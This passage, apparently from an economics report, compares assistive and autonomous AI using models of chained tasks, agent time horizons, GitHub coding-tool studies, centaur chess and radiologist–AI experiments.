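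These results depend on how long it takes to check a chain. In the model, the time doesn't grow with the number of steps, although Demirer and colleagues say that a small increase per step wouldn't change the logic. In our example with q = 0.9, the chain takes less time than three separate checks only if its final check takes less than 24 minutes. An analyst who wants to know whether a finished report counts paused accounts correctly may have to go back to the original query, which could easily use up the time saved. The model also assumes that checks catch every error and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely.

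### Neighbouring steps

In a chain, AI may do a step that people would do better. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps, with times shown here in minutes.

| | By hand | One AI attempt, including the check | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 25 | 25 | 95 percent |
| Second step | 6 | 3.5 | 30 percent |
| Third step | 8 | 4 | 90 percent |

If the firm assigns each step separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. The second step takes a person 6 minutes, but it takes AI almost 12 once failed attempts are included. Giving AI all three steps as one chain takes only 15.6 minutes, because nobody has to do the first step or check it. The firm therefore gives AI the second step, at which it fails seven times out of ten, because that step lies between two others that AI does well.

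Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the job is quickest without AI, at 28 minutes. If the two good steps are next to each other, a chain can cover both, and the job takes about 24 minutes. Two jobs with the same steps can therefore differ in how much AI takes over, so it is risky to forecast automation by counting the tasks AI can do.

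In the longer run, a chain may also lower pay. In Demirer and colleagues' model, wages rise with the range of skills a job requires, and a worker needs no skill in steps that she neither does nor checks. Suppose each of the three ten-minute checks requires one unit of skill. At q = 0.9, a worker who checks every step needs three units of skill for 33 minutes, which costs 100 units of pay. A worker who checks only the last step needs one unit of skill for 14 minutes, which costs 14. Checking every step then costs about seven times as much as the chain, compared with about two and a half times if wages don't change. But this assumes that someone who knows nothing about the earlier steps can still judge the final result.

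### Why progress can look flat and then jump

Another example from Demirer and colleagues has an easy step and a hard step, which take 14 minutes by hand. Let α be the general quality of AI, between 0 and 1. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹.

| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No AI | 14 minutes |
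| 0.5 to about 0.92 | AI does the easy step, and a person checks it | Falls from 14 to 10.3 minutes |
| Above about 0.92 | AI does both steps, and a person checks once | Falls from 10.3 to 4 minutes |

Better AI makes no difference until α reaches 0.5. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.92 saves less than 4 minutes, with each further improvement saving less than the one before. Raising it from 0.92 to 1 saves more than 6 minutes. The value of a small improvement in quality rises nearly thirtyfold at the point where the firm switches to the chain.

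A firm's costs don't jump when it switches to handing over whole jobs, because both arrangements cost the same at that point. But who does the work changes abruptly, and so does how much the firm gains from further progress. A firm that has seen only modest returns from better assistants can therefore be close to the point where it would save money by no longer checking intermediate steps, so small recent gains are weak evidence that autonomy would add little.

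### What the task data show

Demirer and colleagues look for signs of chains in two collections of tasks. One covers 872 American occupations, and a language model put each occupation's tasks into a plausible order. The other covers 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had documented the order of the steps. The study uses Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude to identify which tasks people give to AI.

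Tasks done with AI form runs that average 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than when the tasks are shuffled at random. Demirer and colleagues also compare similar tasks in different occupations, and find that a task is 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task next to it is. Tasks two places away make no clear difference.

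They also test whether people use less AI when the tasks it could do are scattered. People do use less AI in the business processes where those tasks are scattered, even when the number of such tasks is the same. The estimate for occupations is too imprecise to tell.

This fits the theory, but other explanations fit too. An average of 1.45 means that more than half of the runs contain only one task. The data don't show whether anyone checked the output between two neighbouring tasks, so a longer run may consist of separate pieces of assistance. People may also use AI for neighbouring tasks because they need the same files or already have a conversation open. Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

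### Longer tasks and the cost of failure

Longer chains of steps are less reliable, and an agent that fails still costs money. Researchers often describe reliability with a time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the 50 percent horizon, T, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

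The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate as they work through a task, much as radioactive atoms decay. The probability of completing a task of L hours is then 0.5^(L/T), so the agent needs 2^(L/T) attempts on average. If running the agent costs c and checking it costs v, both per hour of human work replaced, each success costs

(c + v) × L × 2^(L/T).

A person paid w per hour costs w × L, so the agent is cheaper only for tasks shorter than T × log₂(w/(c + v)).

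Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, while running the agent and checking it cost $10 each. The agent is then cheaper for tasks up to 2.3 times its horizon T, or 23 hours if T is 10 hours. Making the agent free to run would raise this limit to 33 hours, while doubling its horizon would raise it to 46. Cheaper computing helps less than better reliability, partly because it doesn't reduce the cost of checking.

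Assuming a constant failure rate may be too pessimistic. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data found that a rate that falls as the agent gets further into a task fits about as well. The number of attempts is then 2^((L/T)^κ), with κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models he examined. The curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies even slower growth, with 1 + (L/T)^β attempts. The table compares the three for T = 10 hours and the same prices, with κ = 0.7 and β = 1 as illustrative values.

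| Length of task | Person | Agent, constant failure rate | Agent, declining failure rate | Agent, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $500 | $141 | $153 | $150 |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $1,600 | $1,230 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $12,800 | $4,980 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $410,000 | $31,200 | $14,400 |

The formulas nearly agree up to 20 hours and then differ enormously, but in all of them the agent becomes more expensive than the person, at 23, 33 or 40 hours depending on the formula. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption behind METR's curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The assumption holds up reasonably well for tasks longer than half an hour, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was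 therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

All three columns also assume that the agent starts over after a failure. If a person checks a 40-hour task every 10 hours and the agent repeats only the part that failed, the cost under a constant failure rate is four times $400, or $1,600, instead of $12,800. So a supervised agent can be much cheaper than an autonomous one for long tasks.

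### How reliable agents are now

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks of about five hours half the time, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12 hours. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the second estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the prices above and a constant failure rate, the agent would be cheaper than a person for tasks of up to 12 hours if its horizon is 5.3 hours, and up to 153 hours if its horizon is 66.

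METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest results, which come from a set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

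AI also performs much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

A success rate also depends on how good the work has to be. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A firm with the same standard would have to keep people in that work for now, whatever the models cost.

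### What would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about the cost of accuracy and the other about its value. Li and colleagues treat the labour saved as roughly proportional to the uncertainty removed, but in a chain of steps the last few points of accuracy can be the most valuable. Suppose a job has ten steps and each check takes ten minutes. If a person checks every step, raising q, the accuracy on each step, from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the human time from 111 minutes to 101 (9 percent). If a person checks only once, at the end, the same improvement cuts it from 29 minutes to 11 (more than 60 percent). A steeply rising cost of accuracy therefore keeps people in the work only if the cost rises faster than the value of the extra accuracy.

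The choice also depends a lot on how checking time grows with the length of the work. If it grows in proportion, as in the calculations on task length, checking less often saves nothing and raises the risk of failure. If each check takes about the same time however much work it covers, firms have a reason to check less often. Suppose a check always costs $50, running the agent costs $10 per hour of human work replaced, and the failure rate is constant. The cheapest policy is then to check about every 6 hours of work if the agent's horizon is 10 hours, and about every 10 hours if it is 20. Firms would therefore check better agents less often, but people would stay involved in long projects.

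Researchers could measure this by giving reviewers AI work of different lengths with known errors, and recording how long they take and how many errors they miss. The answer probably varies between fields, because automatic tests can make some checks on code very quick, while a legal argument may take nearly as long to check as to write.

It would also help to follow the same jobs through several generations of models. If Li and colleagues are right, people's share of the work should shrink gradually as AI gets cheaper, and they should be left with the hardest cases. If Demirer and colleagues are right, several checks should disappear at once, and AI should take over some steps that people still do better, along with the adjacent steps. Totals for the whole economy can't distinguish between these predictions, because thousands of firms that each reorganise abruptly at different times would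 together produce a smooth curve.

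## Software: what each generation of coding tools added

Software is the best test of how much benefit assistive tools bring before autonomous agents arrive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the most detailed study, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. Supervised agents raised coding activity about three times as much as autocomplete did, and autonomous agents added about as much as autocomplete. The number of finished programs rose far less than the amount of code.

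### Three generations on GitHub

Programmers on GitHub save their work in *commits*, small bundles of related changes. When a piece of work is ready, they open a *pull request* to ask others to review the changes and merge them into the project. Now and then they publish a *release*, a numbered version for people to use. Demirer and colleagues measured output at each stage.

The study compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who didn't, using the second group's activity from exactly one year earlier. Going back a year reduces the problem that, by 2025, many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately. Each comparison developer also had to have opened a pull request on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy.

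The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of what each developer produced before.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | – | 30 |

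Commits rise by about 40 percent with autocomplete alone, 140 percent with autocomplete and supervised agents, and 180 percent with autonomous agents as well. There is no figure for autonomous agents' effect on releases because they can't publish a release themselves.

Most people who adopt autonomous agents also use supervised ones, so Demirer and colleagues separated their effects by who wrote each commit. They attributed commits written by an autonomous agent to autonomy, and any rise in the developer's own commits to supervised agents. This may overstate what autonomy adds, because the developer would probably have done some of the autonomous agent's work with a supervised one.

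As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23 percent more commits months later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23 percent is an upper limit on the bias. That is small compared with the effect of supervised agents, but not compared with autocomplete's 36 percent.

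*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of autocomplete at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers. Those with access to autocomplete completed 26 percent more tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. Demirer and colleagues had no comparable trials to check their estimates for agents.

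### The share that came from assistance

Whether assistance captured most of the gain depends on whether supervised agents count as assistance.

| Share of the total gain | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 20 percent | 81 percent |
| Pull requests | 7 percent | 52 percent |
| Projects worked on | 26 percent | 74 percent |
| Releases | 33 percent | 100 percent, by construction |

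Strictly speaking, a supervised agent isn't an assistant, and without supervised agents, assistance delivered less than half of the gain on every measure. But for someone who worries mainly about taking people out of the work, the right-hand column matters more, because developers got between half and four-fifths of the measured gain in coding activity while still directing the AI as it worked. Autonomous agents do best on pull requests partly because they deliver their work as pull requests, which a person still has to review.

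These shares are approximate because the autocomplete figures describe people who adopted it in 2022, while the agent figures describe people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom presumably had autocomplete already. If agents multiply the output of a developer who already uses autocomplete, the total gain in commits is about 230 percent, and autocomplete's share of that gain falls from 20 to 16 percent.

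The averages also give someone who rarely writes code as much weight as a full-time programmer. The gains in commits look quite different when Demirer and colleagues split developers by how active they were beforehand.

| Earlier activity | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85 percent | 217 percent | 105 percent |
| Second quarter | 26 percent | 113 percent | 35 percent |
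| Third quarter | 21 percent | 79 percent | 17 percent |
| Most active quarter | 21 percent | 62 percent | 7 percent |

Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives gains of roughly 23, 70 and 11 percent. Commits then double instead of nearly tripling, and autonomous agents account for about a tenth of the increase. By early 2026, these agents had added little for the people who write most of the code.

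A more serious problem is that AI became more capable while people were giving it more freedom. The autocomplete of 2022 ran on a far weaker model than the agents of 2025. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits stabilized while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025. Early autocomplete users saw no such rise, and their tool's model didn't change during the period. Some of the gain credited to agents must therefore come from better models. An assistant built on a 2025 model would presumably have outperformed the one in the table, and Demirer and colleagues also left out chatbots, so 20 percent probably understates what assistance can do.

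### Why so little reached users

To explain why the gains shrink from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. Lines of code go into files, files into commits, and so on up to releases. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

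(θ × A^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ measures how much the next stage depends on the material it receives, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which reduce the formula to

(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Setting A = 3.28 in the formula gives a predicted growth factor of 1.54 for the number of files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives the predicted growth in commits, and so on. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an unlimited supply of code.

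| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51 percent | 54 percent | 59 percent |
| Commits | 36 percent | 30 percent | 32 percent |
| Pull requests | 11 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| Projects worked on | 14 percent | 13 percent | 14 percent |
| Releases | 10 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent |

If the model is right, 2022 autocomplete tools already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing can deliver. Further gains would have to come from AI that helps with later stages, such as assembling changes and preparing them for review.

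Supervised agents seem to help with more than producing code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, if the agents had only produced more code, commits would have risen by about 32 percent and releases by 9 percent. Commits actually rose by 109 percent and releases by 20 percent. They conclude that the human bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as tools improve.

The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate, and the paper calls the exercise suggestive. The estimate uses five numbers for a single tool and assumes the same elasticity at every stage. It also assumes that effort at later stages stays fixed, although people who save time writing code can spend it on reviewing.

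The evidence is more limited for releases than for commits, because most developers rarely publish a release. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases. The estimated effects of Copilot's supervised agent and Codex are close to zero, with wide margins of error.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the extra software. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps did not increase. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

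The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. Some apps may need longer than three months to attract users. App stores also exclude the software that companies write for their own use, so flat usage doesn't show that the extra code was worthless.

### When assistants came first

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that agents added little to open-source projects that had used AI assistants first, as would be expected if assistants had already captured most of the gain. The projects they studied began to receive pull requests from agents mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. In 401 of them, there was no trace of earlier AI tools. Another 117 already contained settings files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf, which are code editors with built-in AI.

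The researchers matched each project with up to three others with similar activity, the same programming language and the same history of using AI editors. They then estimated how the projects' output and code quality changed once agents arrived.

| Average change after agents arrived | Agents came first | Assistants came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36 percent | +3 percent |
| Lines added | +77 percent | −6 percent |
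| Complexity of the code | +35 percent | +43 percent |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +18 percent | +19 percent |

Where assistants came first, commits rose by 16 to 28 percent for about three months, but by the sixth month they were about 35 percent below the expected level. The average increase of 3 percent is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −14 to +23 percent, but the gap between 3 and 36 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

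Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns, in which projects that had already gained from assistants had less left to gain from agents. But the two groups also differ in popularity and activity. The median project that started with assistants had 423 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, compared with 68 for the median project that started with agents. It had also received six times as many pull requests. Large, popular projects tend to review changes more carefully, so they may be slower to accept agents' changes.

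Agents also opened a smaller share of the pull requests in these projects, on average about 5 percent of all those the projects had ever received, compared with 17 percent in projects where agents came first. Any tool that contributes so small a share is unlikely to raise output by a third, whichever tools came before it.

The label "assistants first" is also doubtful, because these editors had agents of their own by early 2025 and chatbot use leaves no trace in the project. The comparison may instead show what autonomous agents add when people already have supervised agents. If so, the result fits the GitHub data, where autonomous agents raised the commits of the most active developers by only 7 percent.

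Commit counts don't reflect the rise in complexity, a measure of how hard code is for people to follow. The rise persisted after the burst of extra commits ended, and complex code makes later changes slower. Agents may not be the whole cause, though, because complexity in the projects with earlier assistants was already unusually high two months before the first agent pull request.

A study of Cursor's customers suggests that supervised agents add a lot even where people already have assistants. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz published by Cursor, describes research by the economist Suproteem Sarkar on organisations that were already using the editor when the company made its agent the default. These organisations then merged 39 percent more pull requests, relative to the trend at organisations without Cursor, and the share of changes they later reversed didn't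 rise significantly. Cursor sells the agent, but the finding agrees with the large effect of supervised agents on GitHub.

Users soon moved from assistive tools to agents once agents worked well. Truell's *The third era of AI software development* reports that in March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users. By early 2026 it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, and autonomous agents running on remote computers created 35 percent of the pull requests Cursor's own staff merged.

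### Work that assistants had not opened up

Some of the gain from agents is work that a developer would not have attempted with an assistant. Quispe and Xu examined the programming languages that 5,346 developers used before and after their first visible use of Claude Code, with later adopters as the comparison group. These developers could already use ChatGPT and Copilot, so the change shows what agents added beyond assistive tools.

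In the month of adoption, developers worked in 2.5 more languages than expected. Before that, they averaged 0.9 a month, which is below one because many had months with no public work. They also started using 1.2 more languages that were new to them, about four times the usual monthly rate of 0.3. Developers who had previously used few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers who had used more.

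The number of languages in use was still 0.7 above the expected level two months later, but the increase had largely faded within a year. Developers used 1.7 extra languages in the adoption month even when Quispe and Xu excluded every commit with Claude as a co-author, so the effect doesn't come only from code that Claude wrote.

Someone who decides to write an iPhone app in an unfamiliar language may install Claude Code for that reason, so the timing alone doesn't show that the agent caused the change. Quispe and Xu therefore describe their results as associations. They also assume, without testing it, that assistants can't make using an unfamiliar language worthwhile. They argue that an assistant's suggestions help only someone who can judge and adapt them, while an agent can also run the code and fix its own errors. Producing working code in a language is different from learning it.

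*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that compares the tools more directly. Twenty students worked on similar programming problems with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands, for 40 minutes each. All of them used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent before.

| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25 percent | 60 percent |
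| User's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent required less of the students' attention but didn't finish sooner, so they could produce more only by doing something else while it worked.

This study comes closest of these to changing the AI's autonomy while keeping its ability the same, because the model behind the agent was also available in Copilot. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so the additional correct solutions came from people and agents working together. This supports the case for supervised agents more than the case for autonomy.

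But the sample is tiny, and three of the four researchers list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. More than half of the students understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and many would still rather use Copilot in future.

### Why the studies disagree

In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers believed AI had sped them up, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

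That result describes early 2025 tools and should no longer be used to judge coding agents. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks an estimated 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower). The new recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower).

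METR thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. So the trial missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from joining.

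Studies disagree partly because the tools improved and partly because the baselines differ. METR compared AI with no AI at all, so its trials can't show whether assistance or autonomy made the difference. Sarkar's study and the one by Chen and colleagues compared agents with assistants, which comes closer to measuring what agents add beyond assistance. The developers also differ. METR recruited experts on mature projects, while occasional programmers raise the averages in the GitHub data.

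The studies also count different things. A trial with fixed tasks measures how long the same work takes, but people with AI choose different work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. AI made her ten times as fast, but if the dashboard was worth only two hours of her time, she would never have built it without AI, and she gained one hour, not nine. Epoch AI similarly argues that the time needed to reproduce the output of OpenAI's Codex project by hand overstates what engineers gained, because without AI they would have built less or something different.

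Between February and April 2026, a METR survey (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly programmers and researchers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. In response to one wording, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

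These are opinions, and participants in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

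## Medicine and chess: whether a person and an AI do better than the AI alone

An assistive tool can match an autonomous agent only while the person using it still improves the results. If a doctor reviews an AI's diagnoses without improving them, the hospital pays for her time and gains nothing. If she overrules the AI when it is right, patients are worse off too. Medicine and chess have provided more direct tests of whether the person helps than software has, because researchers can score a person alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same problems.

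### What the person has to add

Suppose an AI gets a share a of its answers right, and a person reviews all of them. She corrects a share f of the wrong answers, but she also overrules a share s of the right ones. Together they get

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

of the answers right. This is better than the AI alone only if (1 − a) × f is larger than a × s. The table assumes that she catches half of the AI's mistakes (f = 0.5).

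| AI alone | With a reviewer who never overrules a right answer | Share of right answers she can overrule before she does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 85 percent | 21 percent |
| 90 percent | 95 percent | 5.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 99.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

As an AI improves, a human reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she might wrongly change. The same reviewer can therefore improve the results of one version and worsen those of the next, even if her own skill hasn't declined.

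### Sixteen years of human-engine teams in chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov helped start a form of chess in which players could consult a computer, and people came to call such teams centaurs. In a 2005 "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had chess engines. The website *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's explanation that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

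According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, so their contribution was often something other than chess judgement. They had some time for this, since games in the freestyle series gave each side 60 to 90 minutes plus 15 to 30 seconds a move (*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*).

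*AI in Chess* dates the centaur era from 1998 to about 2014, roughly 16 years. The end date is approximate because no single match marked the end. The site also puts the best engine about 820 rating points above the best human, who would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games under the standard rating formula. A much weaker player might still occasionally notice something an engine misses, so the rating gap doesn't prove that a person has nothing to add.

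Correspondence chess is a better test. Players have days for each move and may use engines, so anyone who still improved on the engine would sometimes beat opponents who didn't. *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, gives results for three recent top-level events. The world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and the next one 13, with no decisive games in either. A 2024 qualifying event had 136 draws and one decisive game. The loser of that game blundered with a move that wasn't among the engine's top five suggestions, and this was the only visible human contribution in the 276 games.

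These figures come from a forum post, and they don't show that people make engines worse. Engines may now play so well that neither side can force a win, which would leave people nothing to add. Some players still saw a role for people in preparing openings. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, an interview with the American player Wolff Morrow, presents this preparation as joint work between person and engine. But Marginal Revolution reports that a program now even chooses between engines, a job people used to do.

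Chess was unusually easy for AI to take over completely because the engine has the whole position, the rules never change, and everyone agrees on who won. In medicine, a doctor may have information about a patient that the AI lacks, so the 16 years in chess aren't a forecast for medicine.

### What the experiments on teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where they do better than either alone. Assistive AI can beat autonomous AI on quality only if there is synergy. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results.

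| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects measured | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations, which lets researchers combine tests with different scales. In both periods, AI clearly helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

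The average in the 2024 data combines gains and losses. Teams gained 0.46 over the better of the two when the person was stronger, and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People who sorted bird photographs scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, which means they corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per hundred pictures. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that people are least able to supervise AI on tasks where it outperforms them.

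The kind of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27 when choosing from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creative tasks rests on only 34 effects and could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is less likely to be. Creative work often combines an idea with a lot of routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person had the last word.

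Dividing the work might therefore help with decisions too. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to conclude much. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a pattern to test, not a causal finding.

The pooled results may understate how well teams do. The comparison between the team and the better of the person or AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 analysis, from 54 experiments, and the team's loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 without the outliers. This comparison also slightly overstates the baseline, because chance partly determines which of the two measured averages is higher. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) went back to all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found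 that most experiments didn't tell people whether their answers were right, so participants had no chance to learn. The experiments that did showed somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points from working with AI. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because the gains are relative to the person alone, which makes them augmentation in Vaccaro and colleagues' terms. The more important result is that people also gained on problems the AI couldn't solve by itself, so the person was still contributing on at least those problems.

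### Why each X-ray should go to the doctor or to the AI

The most careful medical study of this question is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served as the right answer.

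The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants. Ideal use of both the AI's estimate and the radiologist's own judgement would have been more accurate than 86 percent of them, so working together could have improved accuracy. But when the radiologists saw the AI's estimate, they moved their own estimates 18 percent closer to it, took 4 percent longer, and were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4 percent.

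Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two estimates as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

The second mistake, double-counting, can make a radiologist too confident. Say she starts at even odds, sees a shadow, and puts the chance of disease at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also reports 80 percent, based on the same shadow. If she treats its report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and ends up at 94 percent, even though the AI has added no new evidence. In the economists' model, a doctor who double-counts can end up further from the truth than she began, while one who only underweights the AI always moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

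The researchers grouped the readings by how double-counting should affect them, then checked how the AI's help had actually affected them. The average error across all readings was 0.22, on a scale from 0 for a confident right answer to 1 for a confident wrong one.

| Expected effect of the AI's help | Share of readings | Measured change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 25 percent | −0.095 |
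| Unclear | 52 percent | +0.032 |
| Harm | 23 percent | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero, because the AI's help did a lot of good in a quarter of readings and a little harm in most of the others.

This is why the economists would usually give a case either to the AI or to a doctor who doesn't see the AI's estimate. When the AI gave a disease a very low probability, seeing that estimate helped the radiologists, but the AI alone did better. When the AI's estimate was uncertain, the radiologists did better without it. The best division of cases also depends on what a mistake costs. At $10 for a radiologist's time per patient, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, mostly without AI. Compared with having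 radiologists read everything, this arrangement makes fewer mistakes and saves about $4.90 per patient.

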